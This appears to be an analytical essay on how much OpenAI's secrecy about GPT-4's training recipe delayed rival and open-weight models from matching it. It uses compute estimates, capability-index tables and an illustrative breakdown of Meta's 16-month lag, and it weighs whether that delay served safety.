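Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold compute gap. It doubts that copying published or leaked methods can cover the rest, because richer laboratories can copy them too, and followers still need months to train a new model after learning the methods.

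In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Around the same time the US government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu AI reportedly postponed some releases. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, up from three to six months. If that happens, it will be hard to tell whether reduced access to model outputs or to chips was responsible, since Chinese developers are losing both at once.

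## Whether secrecy lengthened the lag

An open model first matched GPT-4 in July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. Secrecy lengthened that lag if an open model would have caught up sooner had OpenAI published the full recipe at release, including the architecture, size, training settings, and data mixture with its sources and filters, while withholding the weights and training text. Nobody can observe when that would have happened, so any estimate of the delay has to come from comparisons.

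If OpenAI had published a full report, it would still have sold access to GPT-4, so everyone would still have seen how good the model was. The leak of July 2023 also limits how much publication could have changed. Anyone who believed the leak learned GPT-4's approximate size, number of training tokens and mixture-of-experts design only four months later than a full report would have allowed. The data mixture, training settings and methods for predicting performance stayed secret for much longer.

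### Three answers

The GPT-4 technical report assumes that disclosure would have helped competitors, and Sutskever said so in interviews. The best argument for this view comes from Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, although it ranks ideas well below chips and skill as an obstacle. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which each published dataset, small model, software tool or detail of method makes the next model easier to build. A company that withholds everything at once might therefore delay its followers by more than the sum of the delays from withholding each piece separately. He advised leading developers to discuss privately the risks of disclosing key insights, avoid releasing large new datasets, and spend more on information security. Judging by his figures, published knowledge also seems to save labor. OpenAI had a core team of about 25 for GPT-3, while Meta needed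 11 people for its replication two years later.

Others think that access to chips and money determined when open models caught up. Cottier's ranking of compute as the main obstacle supports this view, as does Riedl's remark that anyone with OpenAI's resources could do the same work. Open developers had hardly attempted a model of GPT-4's size before the spring of 2024. Among the open models for which Epoch AI lists a compute estimate, Falcon-180B had the largest training run before April 2024, and it used less than a fifth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. Since none of these developers had trained a model near GPT-4's size, the withheld details can't have been what stopped them from matching it.

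A third view is that OpenAI gave away its most valuable secret by releasing the product. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever", because other laboratories work out what the leader has done and copy it. They point out that outsiders had good clues about OpenAI's reasoning models before o1-preview came out. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step and had hired Noam Brown, known for his work on game-playing AI. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on having models do more computation before answering.

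In an OpenAI podcast in April 2025, Sam Altman asked three people who had worked on GPT-4.5 how small a team could now retrain GPT-4. Alex Paino, who had helped lead GPT-4.5's pre-training, thought five to ten people could probably do it. Daniel Selsam suspected that anything is far easier once someone else has done it, because the hard part is having the conviction to try.

Sutskever had said that GPT-4 took nearly the whole company. The drop to Paino's five to ten people may not be due to knowledge of the recipe alone, because they would also have OpenAI's software and chips. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-written summary of the podcast, attributes the change to experience and better systems, and a technical report would have passed on little of either. Selsam's point applies to outsiders too, but GPT-4's release had already given them the knowledge he describes.

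### GPT-3 and GPT-4

The first open model that was arguably equal to GPT-3 appeared 23 months after it, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's method. An open model matched GPT-4 in 16 months without a published method to follow. Hardly anyone believes that secrecy shortened the lag, so other differences between the two cases must outweigh whatever effect it had.

Investment is the largest difference between the GPT-3 and GPT-4 cases. After ChatGPT, companies were willing to pay for training runs that few would have considered in 2020. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta used about 88 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as for OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3. Meta still took seven months less to catch up with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.

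The available chips and the developers trying to catch up had also changed since GPT-3. Nvidia's H100 was much faster than the chips available to developers trying to match GPT-3, but demand for it was very high in 2023. Meta began replicating GPT-3 about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, but by the time GPT-4 was released, it was already building models meant to compete with the best.

Comparing open followers with closed ones removes some of these differences, because both kinds of developer faced the same market. DeepMind announced Gopher, the first closed model clearly better than GPT-3, about five months before Meta released OPT-175B. The first closed models to equal GPT-4 also came about five months before their open counterpart, Llama 3.1 405B. If secrecy about the method had hurt open developers more than closed ones, the second gap should have been longer. But the match depends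 partly on counting from Gopher. Naver had announced a model plausibly as good as GPT-3 about seven months earlier, and counting from that model makes the first gap nearly a year.

A published recipe also doesn't seem to remove much trial and error. Based on Cottier's central estimates, OpenAI's total compute bill for GPT-3 was about 4.1 times the cost of the final run. The ratio was still 3.5 for OPT-175B, which Meta built after GPT-3's settings had been published. The estimates are uncertain enough that the real saving could be larger, but nothing in them indicates that it was.

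### Closed rivals without the recipe

Google and Anthropic also lacked the details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, but neither had to find funding for an open release. The time they took to match GPT-4 is therefore a guide to how long well-equipped developers needed without those details.

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after GPT-4 | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
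| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | 4 | closed | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 119.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 15 February 2024 | 11 | closed | not given | 127.78 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 26 February 2024 | 11 | closed | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 121.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 11.5 | closed | not given | 126.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 16 | open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.05 |
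| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 24 July 2024 | 16 | open, non-commercial | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 127.60 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 13 August 2024 | 17 | closed | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 130.84 |

The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the original GPT-4 has 125.96. Grok-2's score is for an updated version from December. The compute figure for Claude 2 is speculative. Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March, a few days after the date in its version name.

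Google's Gemini Ultra may have been a slightly earlier rival to GPT-4. Google announced it on 6 December 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4, and opened it to paying users on 8 February 2024. Google reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU with a method that samples 32 answers to each question, but 83.7% with five worked examples, the method OpenAI had used when it reported 86.4% for GPT-4. February 2024 is therefore the safer date for the first closed rival, whichever Google model is used.

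About 11 of the 16 months of lag were common to everyone outside OpenAI, and about five were particular to the open developers. Not knowing the recipe can't easily explain those five months, because Google and Anthropic didn't know it either. They did have some advantages in knowledge, though. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, including the people listed first on the GPT-3 and scaling-laws papers. People who change jobs take a good deal of unpublished skill with them, even if they reveal nothing confidential.

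The five-month figure also depends on which version of GPT-4 is the target. If it is the June 2023 version, which scored lower, Google still needed 11 months, but Llama 3 70B passed it after 13, so the difference between closed and open followers is only about two months.

It is also unclear whether being open contributed much to the delay. Mistral AI and xAI were both founded in 2023, Mistral by researchers from Meta and DeepMind. Mistral released its weights and xAI at first did not, yet both passed GPT-4 within three weeks of Meta. Experience and an early start seem to explain the order in which companies caught up better than whether they released their weights. Secrecy also seems unlikely to have kept newcomers out, since these two companies reached GPT-4's level about a year and a half after they were founded.

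### What followers tried and abandoned

If secrecy delayed other labs by a lot, some of the delay should have come from running experiments whose results OpenAI already had. The evidence is limited, because Google and Anthropic published little about their failures. Meta published more, and much of what it tried and abandoned was work it would still have done if it had known GPT-4's recipe.

Meta considered a mixture of experts, which GPT-4 used if the leak is right, but chose a dense model. It also tried reinforcement learning in post-training and preferred a simpler method, although OpenAI had disclosed that it used reinforcement learning for GPT-4. Meta still reached GPT-4's level with these different methods. Following GPT-4's recipe might have saved Meta some compute or made its training run unstable.

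The experiments on model size were cheap. The largest of Meta's small training runs used 10²² FLOP. With 1,024 H100 chips at the speed Meta later achieved, such a run takes

10²² / (1,024 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 24,000 seconds,

or just under seven hours. A hundred of them would add up to less than 3% of the compute for the final model. Meta would probably have run them even with GPT-4's figures in hand, since the best size depends on the training text, and its text was different.

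The recipe would have helped most with data. If OpenAI had published a mixture with a large share of code, for example, Meta might have corrected its neglect of programming in Llama 2 several months earlier. Falcon-180B scored poorly for its compute, perhaps because its developer, like Meta, had enough money but the wrong data, though post-training could also be the cause.

Some problems would have arisen however much OpenAI published. During the GPT-4.5 run, its engineers faced several faults with apparently unrelated symptoms. According to Deciphr AI, they voted on the likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in a simple summation in the PyTorch software library. The team also found that new hardware fails often at first and becomes more reliable only later in a run. OpenAI met these problems even though it had the complete recipe for GPT-4, so a follower moving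 to a much larger cluster would also have met problems of its own.

### Dividing up the 16 months

The following division of Meta's 16 months is illustrative. Meta has not published a project calendar, so the dates are partly inferred, and the figures for chips and research are guesses.

| Part | Guess (months) | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until enough chips were ready | 8 | 5–11 | Meta received many H100s in 2023 and announced two large clusters in March 2024 |
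| Until research and data were ready | 11 | 6–12 | the training text runs to the end of 2023 |
| Training | 3 | 2.5–4 | 67 days at full speed, plus interruptions and any time on fewer chips |
| Post-training and release | 2.5 | 1.5–3 | the model was still in training in mid-April 2024 |

The first two parts overlap, because researchers can prepare data and test ideas while they wait for chips. Training starts when the slower of the two is finished:

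lag = max(chips, research) + training + post-training

With the guesses in the table this gives 11 + 3 + 2.5 = 16.5 months, close to the actual 16.

A recipe shortens only the research, so it speeds up the model's release only until the wait for chips becomes the limit. The next table shows how many months earlier the model would have appeared, for three dates when the chips might be available and three guesses about how much research time the recipe saves. The calculation is based on 11 months of research without the recipe.

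| Chips ready after | Recipe saves 2 months of research | Saves 4 months | Saves 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 months | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row suggests that secrecy delayed open developers by two or three months, and that without it an equal open model would have appeared around April or May 2024. The table's estimates range from no delay to six months, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. Cottier estimated that what OpenAI withheld about GPT-3 delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI, a much weaker group, by about three months. Those estimates concern working code and prepared data, which GPT-4's recipe would not have included.

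The closed rivals provide a check on the upper end. If Google also needed about five and a half months for training, post-training and release, it started training Gemini 1.5 Pro about five and a half months after GPT-4's release. A recipe couldn't have saved Google more time than that, even if it had made all further preparation unnecessary. The limit is probably lower for Gemini Ultra, because Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini.

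OpenAI's own schedule is a reason to doubt that publishing GPT-4's details would have saved other labs much time. Deciphr AI quotes the GPT-4.5 team as saying that they began work about a year before the training run, when they knew that a big new cluster was coming. The model and systems teams started working closely together six to nine months before the run began. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4, and that Llama 3.1 405B took 47 times as much as Llama 2 70B. If OpenAI needs a year to prepare for an increase of that kind, another lab with GPT-4's details would probably need most of a year too.

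Secrecy may have lengthened the lag by more than the table indicates. If OpenAI had published the recipe, Meta might have aimed for GPT-4's level at once, perhaps on the A100 chips it already had, although publishing GPT-3's recipe had no such effect. Another developer might also have failed to finish a competitive model because it lacked the recipe, and so left no record.

### Whether the delay served safety

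OpenAI gave safety as one of its two reasons for withholding the details. A delay of two or three months would improve safety if people used the time to prepare for something dangerous. According to Sutskever, GPT-4 gave them little to prepare for, and he expected safety to become an important reason for secrecy only with later models.

Delaying GPT-4's release lengthened the lag more than withholding its method did. Cloutier and colleagues put the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days, more than twice the estimated effect of secrecy. During those months outsiders didn't know that the model existed, so rivals had no result to try to match. OpenAI's forecasters had also predicted that a longer delay would reduce the risk of a race.

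Any delay from secrecy doesn't accumulate from one generation of models to the next. If secrecy slows the followers by three months each time, they stay three months further behind than they would have been. The value of that delay depends on what the model can do. Three extra months to prepare for an open model that can break into company networks would matter a great deal to the people who defend them, whereas the same delay for an open GPT-4 mattered mainly for OpenAI's sales.

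Rethink Priorities makes a broader case for secrecy, arguing that published knowledge can bring powerful AI sooner, change who leads and by how much, and increase the number of contenders. Cottier therefore thought it would be good overall if the leading laboratories published less. He also thought developers should question whether they were in a race to publish, because the harm from speeding up AI could outweigh the benefit of publishing first. But he considered compute a better target than data or ideas for limiting dangerous progress, because he expected it to stay essential and thought it the easiest of the three to govern. GPT-4's history fits that preference, since withholding the recipe did not keep the number of contenders down and access to chips decided who could take part.

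### Whether secrecy hastened the rivals

Secrecy can also provoke competition. When Meta released OPT-175B, its researchers complained that restricted access to large models had held back the study of how they work and why they fail. BigScience gave a similar reason for BLOOM, saying that universities, non-profit groups and small companies could hardly study such models. Both projects were reactions to closed models, as was Zuckerberg's later wish not to depend on a few closed companies.

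However, these complaints were mostly about access to the models. OpenAI had published GPT-3's method, but Meta and BigScience still wanted the weights, so a fuller report on GPT-4 would not have removed their motive to build open models. If closed weights led others to build open models sooner, OpenAI could have avoided that only by releasing GPT-4's weights, which would have eliminated the lag.

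The secrecy about method may have had a different effect, because followers had to work out their own methods. If the leak is right, GPT-4's design was expensive and awkward to serve, and publishing it would have tempted others to copy it. Instead, Alibaba and DeepSeek came close to GPT-4's level by mid-2024 with a small fraction of its estimated compute. They might have found these savings anyway, since a cheaper model is worth having whatever OpenAI publishes. But companies that run their own experiments also build up staff and software for the next model, which they wouldn't get from copying a published design. That could be one reason why open developers needed only four to nine months to pass each of OpenAI's later reasoning models and GPT-5, even though OpenAI disclosed no more about those models than it had about GPT-4.
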